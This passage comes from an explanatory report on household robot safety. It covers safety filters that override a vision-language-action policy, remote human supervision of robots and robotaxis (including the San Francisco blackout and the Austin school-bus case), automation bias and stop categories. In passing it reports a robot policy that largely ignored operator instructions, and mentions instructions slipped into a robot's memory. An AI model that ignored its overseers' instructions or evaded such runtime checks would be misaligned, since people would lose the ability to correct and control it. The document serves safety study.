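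Updates create a further difficulty because the 3 million hours are evidence about one policy, and new weights make a new policy. A maker could reasonably argue that most of the evidence still applies after correcting a spelling in a menu. That argument is harder to defend for a retrained network, given that even a slight camera turn changed some outcomes in Wang and colleagues' simulated kitchens. If the maker sends out new weights every month and restarts the count each time, 100 test robots can never support a claim better than 1 in 24,000 hours.

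Devitt and colleagues conclude that approval before sale is no longer workable for machines that change so often, and suggest automated checks that continue throughout a robot's life. Robots already in people's homes could supply the hours of operation needed for testing. A fleet of 100,000, each working an hour a day, would log 3 million hours in a month, but the families who own them would bear the risk that the tests were meant to measure before deployment.

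## Safety filters between the robot's decisions and its motors

A safety filter is a separate component that checks each movement a vision-language-action model (VLA) proposes, just before the motors carry it out. It compares the movement with a stated limit, such as a minimum distance from people, and changes or blocks any movement that would break the limit. Makers can use a safety filter even when they can't prove or test everything the VLA will do. They don't need to know why the VLA proposed a movement, because the check depends only on where the arm is, where the movement would take it and how quickly the arm can stop. A program that calculates these things can be short enough for engineers to examine line by line.

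### A complex controller with a simple backup

One design of this kind, the simplex architecture, has three parts. A complex controller, in this case the VLA, normally runs the robot. A backup controller does something much simpler, such as braking the arm to a stop, and engineers have proved that it does so safely. A decision module monitors the robot and switches from the VLA to the backup before the robot can break a limit. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) stresses that this is a switch, so the backup takes over completely and at once.

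The decision module must switch to the backup while the robot's state is still recoverable. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the backup can keep the robot within its limits from then on. Suppose the arm is moving towards the child at 1 metre per second, is 10 centimetres away and needs 25 centimetres to stop. It hasn't touched anyone yet, but the backup can no longer prevent a collision. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes one way to check whether it's time to switch, which is to calculate what would happen if the robot followed the complex controller for one more step and the backup after that.

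The proof covers the backup and the decision module and assumes nothing about the VLA, so the maker can send out new VLA weights every month without repeating the proof. Each update does, however, weaken the evidence from earlier test hours. The original simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller, so it doesn't help if the computer running the backup crashes.

Some backup controllers are too complicated to prove safe in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace that proof. In one case study, neural networks controlling groups of F-16 aircraft occasionally issued unsafe commands, but the checks provably prevented collisions.

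### Barrier functions

A control barrier function corrects the robot gradually instead of switching controllers. It is a formula, *h*(*x*), that turns the robot's state *x* into a single number. The number is positive while the robot is within the limit, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The filter allows only actions that satisfy

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

where α is a positive constant that the maker chooses. The safety measure *h* may shrink, but the closer it is to zero, the more slowly it has to shrink. If it starts at *h*₀, it can never fall below *h*₀e^(−α*t*), which gets ever closer to zero without reaching it.

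Many actions usually satisfy the condition, and the filter picks the one closest to what the VLA proposed:

$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_{u} \lVert u - u_{\text{VLA}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

In the simplest case, *h* is the distance between the gripper and a motionless child. This distance shrinks at the gripper's approach speed, so the condition limits that speed to α*h*. If α is 2 per second and the gripper is 0.25 metres away, it may approach at up to 0.5 metres per second. If the VLA commands 0.8 metres per second towards the child and 0.3 sideways, the filter cuts the approach speed to 0.5 and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. At 0.1 metres from the child, the limit falls to 0.2 metres per second. If the VLA commands the gripper to move away, the filter changes nothing.

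*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sets α to 10 for a simulated arm. With that value, the formula would let the gripper approach the child at 2.5 metres per second from 0.25 metres away. An arm that brakes at 2 metres per second squared would need more than 1.5 metres to stop from that speed. The proof that *h* stays positive assumes that the arm can slow down as fast as the filter requires, so the maker has to choose a smaller α or include the braking distance in *h*.

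### How fast the arm may move near a child

Stopping takes distance for two reasons. The arm travels at full speed *v* during the delay *t* before the brakes act, and then it slows down at a rate *a*. It can stop within a distance *d* if

$$d \ge vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Suppose again that the child is motionless and 0.25 metres away, and that the arm brakes at 2 metres per second squared. If the robot reacts at once, the highest permitted speed is 1 metre per second. With a delay of 0.1 seconds, it is about 0.82 metres per second. A maker can turn this speed limit into a barrier function by setting *h* = *d* − *vt* − *v*²/2*a*, which is the distance left over after an emergency stop.

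The VLA's delay is a good reason to keep the filter separate from it. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) reports tests on a laptop processor in which one call to the VLA π0.5, in its standard configuration, took 343 milliseconds. If braking had to wait that long, the arm could move at no more than about 0.53 metres per second. The filter's calculation took 2.2 milliseconds or less in 99% of steps.

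### Speed and separation in factories

Factories use the same calculation but also allow for the person's movement. ISO (2025), the international standards body, included this rule, called speed and separation monitoring, in the latest version of ISO 10218-2, its safety standard for industrial robot cells. The robot must slow down as a person approaches, so that it can stop before they meet. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, give the usual formula for the highest permitted speed:

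$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{v_h^2 + (at)^2 + 2a(d - C)} - at - v_h$$

Here *v*ₕ is the speed at which the person approaches, and *C* is an allowance for errors in measuring where they are. If both are zero, the formula gives the 0.82 metres per second of the kitchen example. Other assumptions about the child change the answer a great deal:

| Assumed approach speed | Allowance for error | Permitted speed at 0.25 m |
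|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.82 m/s |
| 1.6 m/s | 0 | 0.10 m/s |
| 1.6 m/s | 10 cm | None; the robot must stop |

The figure of 1.6 metres per second comes from a related standard, ISO 13855. According to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), that standard uses 1.6 metres per second for a walking person and 2 metres per second for a reaching hand. With no allowance for error, the kitchen robot would need to be 1.31 metres from the child to move at 1 metre per second. Even then, the rule wouldn't prevent every contact, because a child can still walk into a stopped robot.

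Parma and colleagues measured how much the rule reduces a robot's output. Their simulated arm repeated a pick-and-place task for 15,000 seconds while the controller processed recorded human movements. Under the standard rule, the arm ran at 15% of its normal speed on average and completed 41 laps. With a barrier function that used the person's measured acceleration to predict the smallest gap between the person and the arm, it ran at 81% and completed 789, but it reached 92.9% of its target points instead of all of them. In a test on a real arm, the arm was sometimes still moving towards the person after the barrier function had fallen below zero, because the person had moved too abruptly for the motors to reverse in time.

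The numbers in the formula also change as a robot is used. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) works through a case in which the reaction takes 60 milliseconds longer, the brakes weaken and the position estimate becomes 10 centimetres less certain. The separation the robot needs then rises by almost a metre, to about 2.86 metres. The paper lists payload, heat, wear and dirty sensors among the possible causes. A kitchen robot carrying a stack of plates could be affected by several of these in one evening.

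ISO 10218 doesn't apply to that kitchen, because ISO limits the series to workplaces where the people near the robot are working adults. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, note that the new version of Part 1 explicitly excludes consumer products for domestic use. A home robot's maker can still use the formula.

### Filters on vision-language-action models

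Three recent studies put barrier functions between π0.5 and a simulated arm. They used SafeLIBERO, a version of the LIBERO tabletop tasks with an extra object in the way. Park's figures in the table are averages over four groups of tasks.

| Study | Obstacle | Runs with a collision, without and with the filter | Task success, without and with the filter | Time added per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
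| Hu and colleagues | Still | 82.9% → 31.1% | 57.8% → 67.5% | 0.36 ms |
| Park and colleagues | Moving | 76.3% → 26.9% | 69.4% → 69.1% | 49 ms |
| Agarwal | Still or moving | 65.6% → 27.3% | 62.9% → 61.4% | About 2 ms, plus 3 ms every fifth step |

The filters prevented more than half of the collisions, the VLA didn't need retraining, and average task success hardly fell. In Hu and colleagues' tests, task success rose because an unfiltered arm often knocked over the obstacle and then couldn't reach its target. Agarwal reran their filter on the same still scenes and measured a collision rate of 30.8%, so the result seems solid.

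The times are harder to compare. Hu and colleagues' 0.36 milliseconds covers only the calculation of the corrected action, not the time other models take to find the obstacle at the start of the run. The system in *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) locates every object again at each step, which takes almost all of the 50 milliseconds between commands.

About a quarter of the filtered runs still ended in a collision, despite the filter's mathematical guarantee. This was partly because Agarwal used a strict definition, counting a collision if the obstacle moved by more than a millimetre. When he counted only runs in which the robot touched the obstacle, the filter cut the rate from 53.9% to 13.2%. In a small trial on a real arm, the robot touched the obstacle in 11 of 16 runs without the filter and 3 of 16 with it. Both filtered rates would still be far too high if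 the obstacle were a child.

Filters can also stop the robot from doing its job. Agarwal counted "safe failures", in which the arm avoided the obstacle but didn't finish the task. In still scenes, these rose from 1.5% of runs to 21.9% when the filter guarded the gripper, wrist and forearm, though many runs that would have ended in a collision became safe successes. Hu and colleagues think the filter's corrections can also make the VLA behave erratically, because they may lift the arm to a height that rarely occurred in training. Small errors grow in imitation learning for the same reason, but here the filter causes the first deviation.

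Some filters use a learned model to judge whether an action is dangerous. *WAtcher* (2026) reports that one such check reached 95.7% balanced accuracy on a prepared benchmark and 85.3% on actions that the robot's own policy proposed. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on safe cases and the accuracy on dangerous cases. If the check was equally accurate on both, 85.3% means it would reject about one in seven safe actions and allow the same share of dangerous ones. The check took 29 milliseconds per action. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that overcautious monitors cause frequent false stops and recommends reporting how often a filter intervenes along with how much harm it prevents.

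### Wrong and outdated positions

Hu and colleagues prove that their filter keeps the gripper from hitting the obstacle if the system identifies the right obstacle and draws a shape that fully encloses it. They attribute most of the remaining collisions to errors in this step, such as picking the wrong object or underestimating its size. The proof also covers only the gripper, so the forearm can still hit the obstacle.

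A safety filter can fail because its position data is out of date. Park and colleagues tested a filter that received the obstacle's exact position at the start of each run but no updates. When the obstacle moved, the filter kept using the old position, and the arm collided in 70.8% of runs, compared with 76.3% with no filter. A child moves more than most obstacles, so a filter that received a child's position only once would be nearly useless in the kitchen, even if its calculations were perfect.

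Tracking the obstacle helps, but a filter can track the wrong object. In 6 of 624 runs in one of Agarwal's tests, a vision-language model gave the obstacle a plausible but incorrect name, and the filter tracked a different object. These errors didn't show up in the overall collision rate, which was the same with the generated names as with corrected ones.

According to the survey, a filter placed just before the motors can still stop a dangerous action when the robot's perception has failed. This is true only if the filter has its own working source of information. If the VLA and the filter both rely on a camera with tea on its lens, neither may detect the child. A laser scanner or a touch-sensitive skin would make the filter more independent but would add cost.

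### Two limits that cannot both be met

Suppose the filter must keep the arm 20 centimetres from the child and 20 centimetres from a hot pan. The arm is between them when the child steps forward, leaving only 30 centimetres between child and pan. No position in that gap satisfies both limits, so even holding the arm still breaks at least one. The filter then cannot calculate the closest permitted action, because no action is permitted.

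The maker has to decide in advance what the robot does when the filter can't find a safe action. Park and colleagues' filter stops the arm, and Parma and colleagues' controller brakes as hard as the motors allow. Agarwal's test system records the problem and carries out the VLA's original action, so it provides no protection when the obstacles leave the least room. Agarwal suggests adding a safe fallback in future versions.

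Stopping is usually the best default, but it can also cause harm. Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, point out that a robot that abandons a task may still be holding a full container. If the kitchen robot halts with the mug tilted over the child, the filter has enforced its distance limit too late to help. A better filter would have ensured that the robot could stop safely at any point in the job, for instance by never letting it carry the mug over a place where the child could be.

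### Hot cups and lamp cords

Some harms don't depend on distance, speed or force. Suppose the robot hands the child a cup of hot tea. The speed-and-separation rule would prevent any handover, whether the tea was scalding or cold, because the robot has to stop before contact. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) explains the usual alternative, power and force limiting, which permits contact as long as the robot touches the person gently enough. This rule doesn't take temperature into account either, so it would allow the robot to hand over scalding tea gently.

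In another example from Tsai and colleagues, a robot moves a desk lamp whose cord has caught around the handle of a glass pitcher. The arm keeps well clear of the pitcher, so a collision filter allows the movement, but the cord pulls the pitcher off the table. The filter would need to represent the connection between the two objects to prevent this.

Researchers are trying to give filters more of this knowledge. Tsai and colleagues describe a filter that restricted an arm more when it carried a cup of water than a dry sponge, and that blocked it from putting a metal cup in a microwave. A filter in *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) predicts where a loose ceiling fixture will fall and brakes the robot before it reaches that spot. Without the prediction, the robot drove under the falling fixture and collided with it. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) tests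 filters that accept limits stated in words. The filters reduced collisions, but collision rates stayed high on two tasks when the filters worked from camera images.

These filters protect against more hazards but lose some of the simplicity that made a filter trustworthy. A network now decides which limit applies, and that network is no easier to verify than the VLA. Tsai and colleagues cite 30 trials of a filter on a four-legged robot. The filter always enforced the limit that the perception system supplied, and all the remaining failures came from misunderstanding the scene or putting the boundary in the wrong place.

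### Whether a few guarantees are enough

Defenders of filters answer that no single component has to prevent every harm. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) argues for several layers. A physical filter can't detect the danger in handing someone a knife, and a model that can is too slow to prevent a collision. The filter should therefore guarantee a few physical limits, while slower models evaluate what the robot ought to be doing. On this view, the filter's narrow scope is a strength, because every extra rule makes it harder to check.

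The argument is convincing for the harms that a filter covers. A cap on the arm's speed near people limits how hard the robot can hit a child, even if the maker installs a different VLA or somebody slips an instruction into the robot's memory. A robot constitution offers no comparable guarantee, because a model can be given a rule and still fail to apply it.

Tsai and colleagues object that passing a check shows only that an action satisfied one version of a requirement, given the information available at the time. A home can differ from what that version assumes in ways nobody anticipated. Their examples are thought experiments, so they don't show how often such harms would happen, and a maker might reasonably deal with fast-moving arms before lamp cords. But speed limits matter less for the hazards on this table, because even a slow, gentle robot can leave the bread knife within the child's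 reach.

A maker can bring some of these hazards within the filter's scope by adding a sensor and a crude rule. With a thermometer in the gripper, for example, the filter could stop the robot from releasing anything above 50°C into a person's hand. That rule is easy to check, but it would prevent the robot from serving the parent a normal cup of tea. Without the rule, the robot could still hand the child the hot mug, even if the maker could truthfully promise that the arm never moves faster than 10 centimetres per second near any person its sensors detect.

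## Directing a robot from a distance

A person watching through the kitchen robot's cameras might notice steam rising from the mug and stop a handover that the safety filter would allow. Many makers of robots and driverless vehicles keep people on call to supply judgement that the software lacks. How much control these people have depends on what they can send to the robot, how quickly it arrives and how many robots they oversee at once.

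### Steering and advising

In teleoperation, the operator controls the robot's movements directly. For example, the operator may wear a virtual-reality headset to watch the robot's camera feed while the robot's arms copy the operator's. In remote assistance, the robot controls its own movements, and the operator answers its questions or suggests what to do next. The robot may refuse a suggestion, as a taxi driver may refuse to turn the wrong way into a one-way street.

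In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven driverless-vehicle companies what their remote workers can do. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its staff can advise a truck but can't steer, brake or accelerate it. Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort. According to its letter, an operator can take over only at 2 miles per hour or less, and can then drive at up to 10. Waymo, which runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States, has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but according to its letter, nobody had used it outside training.

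### Ten commands for a thousand situations

In the 1950s the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby described a limit that applies to any controller, the law of requisite variety. Suppose a robot can meet 1,000 situations that each need a different response, and the operator has 10 commands. Suppose also that the same command leads to a different outcome in each situation. However the operator assigns the commands, at least one of them has to cover 100 or more situations, and it will produce a different outcome in each. The operator therefore can't narrow the results to fewer than 100:

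$$\text{outcomes} \;\ge\; \frac{\text{situations}}{\text{commands}} = \frac{1{,}000}{10} = 100$$

If only one outcome is acceptable, each command can produce it in only one situation, so the operator succeeds in at most 10 of the 1,000.

Real commands usually do better than this because the law's assumptions are strict. "Stop" has much the same effect in thousands of situations, and a parent will accept many different arrangements of plates in the sink. An operator who can point at a spot in the camera image also has far more than 10 commands. But a menu the maker drew up in advance may still lack the command a new situation needs. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that as the company expanded to 15 US cities, its cars kept meeting situations they had no script for.

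Teleoperation largely avoids this problem, since an operator's hands can make an enormous range of movements. It is much more vulnerable to delay.

### Why balance has to be local

A standing humanoid robot behaves roughly like a broom balanced on its end. If its mass is at height *l* above the ankles and is a small distance *x* off balance, gravity pushes it further off:

$$\frac{d^2x}{dt^2} = \frac{g}{l}\,x$$

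Once the robot starts to topple, the deviation grows in proportion to e^(λ*t*), where λ = √(*g*/*l*). With the mass 0.9 metres up, λ is about 3.3 per second, so a deviation grows by a factor of about 1.4 in 0.1 seconds and about 5 in 0.5 seconds. If the mass is 3 centimetres too far forward, it will be about 4 centimetres forward after 0.1 seconds, and the feet can still push it back. After 0.5 seconds it will be nearly 16 centimetres forward, which could easily be beyond the toes, in which case the robot has to take a step or fall.

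Balancing requires very little information. By the data-rate theorem in control theory, a link has to carry more than λ/ln 2 bits per second to stabilise such a system, or about 5 in this case, because the uncertainty about the robot's lean doubles roughly every 0.21 seconds and each bit can halve it. Even a bad telephone line carries far more than that, so delay becomes a problem long before capacity does.

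Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds to the company's US centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. A round trip to a centre abroad would therefore take about half a second, even if the person there reacted instantly. Nobody could reliably balance a humanoid remotely with that delay. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* lists company-reported average one-way delays of 100 to 300 milliseconds or more and a worst case of 500 milliseconds. It also cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous.

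The kitchen robot has wheels and is less likely to topple, but the child is a moving hazard. At 2 metres per second, a reaching hand moves half a metre while the picture travels to an operator abroad, and another half metre while the command comes back. The low-level controllers and the safety filter therefore have to run on the robot, and the operator can only make decisions that will still be right a second or more later.

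Driverless cars divide the work in the same way. The US National Transportation Safety Board describes a collision in Santa Monica in which a Waymo car travelling at 17 miles per hour braked but hit a student on foot, who reported minor injuries. A remote agent in Michigan, who had no part in the braking, then called the emergency services and directed the car to the kerb.

### How many robots one person can help

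Researchers who study human–robot teams estimate the fan-out, or how many robots one operator can manage, from the neglect time, which is how long a robot works acceptably without help, and the interaction time, which is how long the operator needs to help it.

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{neglect time}}{\text{interaction time}} + 1$$

While one robot works alone, the operator can help others, and the added 1 is for the robot receiving help.

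| Robot's need for help | Fan-out | Longest wait if all the robots ask at once |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds every 20 minutes | 41 robots | 20 minutes |
| 30 seconds every 2 minutes | 5 robots | 2 minutes |
| Continuous steering by hand | 1 robot | None |

The formula gives the maximum number of robots per operator, because it assumes that requests arrive one after another and that switching between robots takes no time. An operator with 41 robots would be busy every second of the shift. A company can assign fewer robots to each operator or let a pool of operators share the requests. This helps when requests arrive at random, but much less when one event causes every robot to send a request at once.

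### Search and rescue with and without a supervisor

Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, tested how a human operator affects a robot team's performance. They ran search-and-rescue missions modelled on a contest by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which teams of robots look for objects such as ropes, drills and mannequins standing in for survivors. The first four of the study's 16 missions were earlier runs that all had an operator, so the comparison uses the other 12. In six of these, an operator could freely direct three or four robots. In the other six, the robots explored on their own, and the operator only confirmed the objects they reported.

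| Measure | Supervised teams | Autonomous teams |
|---|---|---|
| Objects found, out of 96 | 90 | 81 |
| Safety-related events | 2 | 3 |
| Average time before the operator looked at a reported object | 1 min 43 s | 1 min 8 s |
| Average time from looking at it to submitting it | 1 min 41 s | 31 s |

Most of the difference in objects found came from one pair of missions, in which an obstacle had created a narrow passage. The autonomous team got stuck and found 7 objects, while the supervised team found 14 with some help from the operator. Results in the other missions were close, and five safety events are too few to show which approach is safer. Both operators were also experts who had each done about 100 runs.

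The operators drove robots by hand for only about two minutes of each half-hour mission. They spent most of the remaining time on what Robinson and colleagues call directed autonomy, such as marking an area as a priority and letting the robots decide how to search it. Even this took attention away from the reports, as the longer waiting times show.

Operators sometimes couldn't tell from a distance whether a robot was following a good plan, making a mistake or broken. One watched a team of robots choose routes that seemed to leave too little time to cover the course, then saw it finish quickly. "I think I predicted incorrectly," the operator said afterwards. In another mission, a robot lingered outdoors because its software treated the open space as a huge unexplored area. An operator also complained of getting no alert when a motor failed and finding out only after noticing that the robot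 hadn't moved.

Taking over from a robot without understanding what it is doing can cause damage. During an earlier cave run, operators who didn't trust the software took manual control, and the robots rolled over and broke some of their hardware. One operator admitted they stepped in more often on a day when robot troubles had put them in a bad mood.

### Seventy people and three thousand cars

Waymo's remote agents don't watch the cars continuously. When a car meets something ambiguous, it sends a question, a free agent answers, and the car decides whether to use the answer. In *Advice, not control*, Waymo reports that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. About half of its agents are in the Philippines.

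That is 43 cars per agent, close to the 41 robots in the table. The website Human Progress argues that such a ratio proves the cars handle almost all situations themselves, and notes that Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three cars. *Avec les manutentionnaires de robotaxis* (Guillaud, 2026) cites a much lower ratio at Cruise, a former competitor, which had 1.5 workers per car, with workers stepping in every 2 to 5 kilometres.

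Waymo's fleet drives over 4 million miles a week, and 70 people working around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week. Even if they were always busy, each mile would get less than 11 seconds of attention, too little for people to be driving the cars remotely. But the ratio doesn't show how often the cars need help, and according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, all seven companies refused to disclose that. In its letter, Waymo says only that requests per mile have fallen considerably and that cars resolve most of their questions before an agent answers.

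### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened nearly a third of San Francisco, including many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an agent to confirm that they may proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in their requests created a backlog.

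Waymo (2026) reported in a filing with California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The first few hours went smoothly. At about 5 p.m. the requests rose far above their usual volume, and some cars waited at intersections for an answer. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, though ordinary traffic caused some of these. In more than 96% of the 1,593 stops, the car eventually drove on by itself.

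The agents might have coped with one round of questions. If all 829 cars had requested help at once and each answer had taken 30 seconds, 70 agents working on nothing else would have needed about six minutes. But a car that got its answer soon reached the next dark signal, and the same agents also served other cities. Waiting cars could also trap others. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) notes that clearing such a jam may require moving cars in a particular order, which is difficult when remote assistance treats each car separately.

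*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the consequences for the city. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent most of a 53-minute call on hold. A stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. The agency counted 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The largest number came after Waymo had suspended its service.

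Waymo has since added an alert for surges in these requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that its cars there send fewer of them. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that the company also improved its arrangements for extra staff, but wouldn't tell city officials how many people it had added. The software changes probably matter more, because they prevent requests that all the cars would otherwise send at once. But they deal with power cuts, and other events can also affect a whole fleet. On 4 July 2026, according to Guillaud, fireworks and traffic jams disrupted Waymo's cars and drained many of their batteries, which made the jams worse.

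### A wrong answer in Austin

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the car sent a remote agent in Michigan the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. The findings are preliminary, and NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

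The car's first decision was correct, but it changed that decision because of a person's mistake. Every company had assured Markey that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, and his office argues that this case casts doubt on the claim. A car can check some kinds of advice much better than others. If an agent suggests a path and a cyclist is in the way, the car's sensors can detect the cyclist. In Austin the agent supplied a fact that the car had been unable to determine, so the car had little basis for rejecting the answer. A more cautious design would require a second agent to confirm any answer that permits a dangerous manoeuvre before the car acts on it, though this would mean more work for the agents.

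### When operators trust the robot too much

People can also rely too heavily on the machine and accept its suggestions without checking them, a habit psychologists call automation bias. Suppose a home robot sends an operator 200 plans a day to approve, and one plan in 1,000 is dangerous. An operator who approves everything will let a dangerous plan through about every five days, but will be right 99.9% of the time, so nothing in the daily work discourages the habit until somebody gets hurt.

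The operators in Robinson and colleagues' study trusted the robots more after watching them work alone, and became less inclined to step in. The robots did well enough to mostly justify this. But one operator, who had orders not to interfere, watched a four-legged robot walk into the grass and fall, and said afterwards that they would normally have moved it away. An operator who has learned to leave the robots alone may miss a time when stepping in would help.

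May Mobility's remote workers often approve driving choices that the vehicle has proposed, according to the company's letter to Markey, which could encourage automation bias. Waymo avoids part of the problem by asking people questions instead of having them watch for hours, and it audits their answers. Makers could also test whether operators still catch dangerous plans by deliberately including some.

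However, a robot that asks for help only when it is unsure won't ask about a mistake it doesn't recognise. If the kitchen robot has learned to sweep leftover objects into the bin, it may be quite sure that the toy should go there too. It would then throw the toy away without asking, and the operator could save it only if they were already watching.

### Remote workers in the home

Some home robots still depend on teleoperation. The best-known is NEO, a humanoid made by 1X. Mielnik's *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (2026) reported in July that operators would steer NEO at first because it couldn't yet work fully autonomously. In October, Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) described NEO as already on sale but controlled by an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset.

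*1X NEO机器人手部大升级* (钟, 2026) reports that 1X uses AI for some tasks and remote workers for the rest. According to the article, this lets the company put robots into homes early, collect data there and gradually make them more capable. The article also cites a *Wired* report that engineers had preprogrammed some of the movements in a demonstration video or steered them live. A buyer who judges the robot by such a video can't tell which skills are the robot's own.

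For the parent, a skilled operator may be the safest choice, since a person will usually recognise a hot mug, a toy and a child who is about to grab a knife. But a robot that needs continuous steering occupies one worker, who can also see into the family's kitchen. At an assumed wage of $15 an hour, the $499 monthly fee would pay for about 33 hours of steering and nothing else. The maker therefore has a strong reason to let the robot do tasks on its own as soon as it can, and the family may not notice the change.

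### Losing the link

A remote operator loses control when the connection fails. Waymo, Aurora and Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that their vehicles can then operate safely on their own, typically by pulling over. Markey's office objects that this assumes the vehicle can find a safe place to stop without the guidance it had requested. That assumption is reasonable on a quiet street but less so in a city-wide traffic jam.

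In San Francisco, many of the cars had a working connection but were waiting for someone to respond. A robot therefore needs a time limit for answers as well as a way to detect a broken link. Aurora says it requires its trucks to stay safe if nobody responds for any reason. Late commands can also be dangerous. If an operator's command to move left arrives five seconds late, a child may have walked round the table and into the robot's path. May Mobility's system blocks expired commands.

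Losing the connection is a bigger problem for a home robot steered by a remote operator than for a robotaxi, because the operator controls all of the robot's movements. When the connection drops, a local program has to take over immediately and bring the robot to a safe stop. A neighbourhood power cut could disconnect many of these robots at once by switching off home routers.

### The case for more autonomy

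Defenders of remote supervision reply that better autonomy gives people more control because each decision they make directs more of the robot's work. In the fan-out example, 30 seconds of help is enough for 2 minutes of work by a poor robot and 20 minutes by a good one. Robinson and colleagues' operators could mark an area on a map and have several robots search it, which nobody could have done by steering each one. A capable robot also eases the limit Ashby described, because it works out the many movements needed to "clear the table but leave the toy" in different kitchens.

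This is a strong reply for anyone who cares about the result rather than how the arm moves. Delay also matters less, because such an instruction stays valid for minutes. But mistakes matter more, as with the one wrong word in Austin. As robots learn to handle the easy cases, the remaining questions get harder and the people who answer them get less practice.

The extra control also depends on the robot following its instructions, and one leading policy in Fei and colleagues' tests largely ignored them. If a robot did this, an operator who could steer it by hand could still save the toy, but one who could only send instructions might be unable to stop the robot from putting it in the bin.

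## Stopping a robot

A parent who sees the robot carrying the toy to the bin may not have time to correct it, but can press a stop button. Engineers have to decide what the motors and brakes should do next, and the right choice depends on the robot's body and what it is holding.

### Three categories of stop

Safety standards for machinery distinguish three categories of stop by what happens to the power. Universal Robots, a Danish maker of robot arms, uses all three:

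| Category | What happens | When the arm uses it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The power goes off at once and the brakes clamp the joints | A fault, or a movement beyond a safety limit |
| 1 | The motors slow the arm to a halt, then the power goes off | Someone presses the emergency stop |
| 2 | The motors slow the arm to a halt and the power stays on | A protective stop, for example when a person enters the work area |

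Universal Robots' *Glossary* explains that when a Category 0 stop cuts the power immediately, each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path. In a Category 1 stop, the motors keep the arm on its path while it slows. If that path curves around a child's head, the Category 1 stop may be safer, even though the power stays on for longer.

A Category 2 stop lets a robot restart quickly. According to the technical manual of OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, the robot may resume by itself once the system has confirmed that nobody is left in the area. In a kitchen, the arm would start moving again whenever the child stepped back from the table. An emergency stop is stricter. ABB, another maker of robot arms, defines it as a state that overrides all other controls, removes power from the motors and lasts until somebody resets it by hand.

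The people nearby also have to know how to stop the robot. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) recounts the 1981 death of Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Japanese factory. Urada climbed over a safety fence to repair a robot and accidentally set it moving, and the arm crushed him. His colleagues didn't know that opening the fence would have cut the power, so they could only watch until someone managed to switch the robot off. A babysitter who has never used the kitchen robot might not know how to stop it either.

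Some controls let a robot move only while somebody permits it. OSHA describes a hand-held, three-position switch for workers who teach a robot its movements from close by. The robot moves only while the worker holds the switch in the middle position. It stops if the worker lets go or squeezes harder, as a frightened person might. Holding a switch all evening while a home robot cleans up would be impractical, so a home robot needs a stop that doesn't depend on constant attention.

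### Why a humanoid falls

Cutting the power works well for an arm on a factory floor because bolts keep its base upright and brakes hold its joints. A walking robot stays upright only while its motors keep correcting its balance. Prather and Keller (2025) warn in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* that engineers must generally assume a humanoid will be unstable in whatever pose its brakes lock it.

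Their survey of current humanoids gives an average height of 163 centimetres and an average weight of 66 kilograms. Suppose the brakes lock all the joints of such a robot while it is leaning by 2 degrees. If it topples like a uniform rigid rod of length *L*, it hits the floor after about 1.5 seconds, and the top of its head lands at a speed of

$$v = \sqrt{3gL} = \sqrt{3 \times 9.8 \times 1.63} \approx 6.9 \text{ m/s}$$

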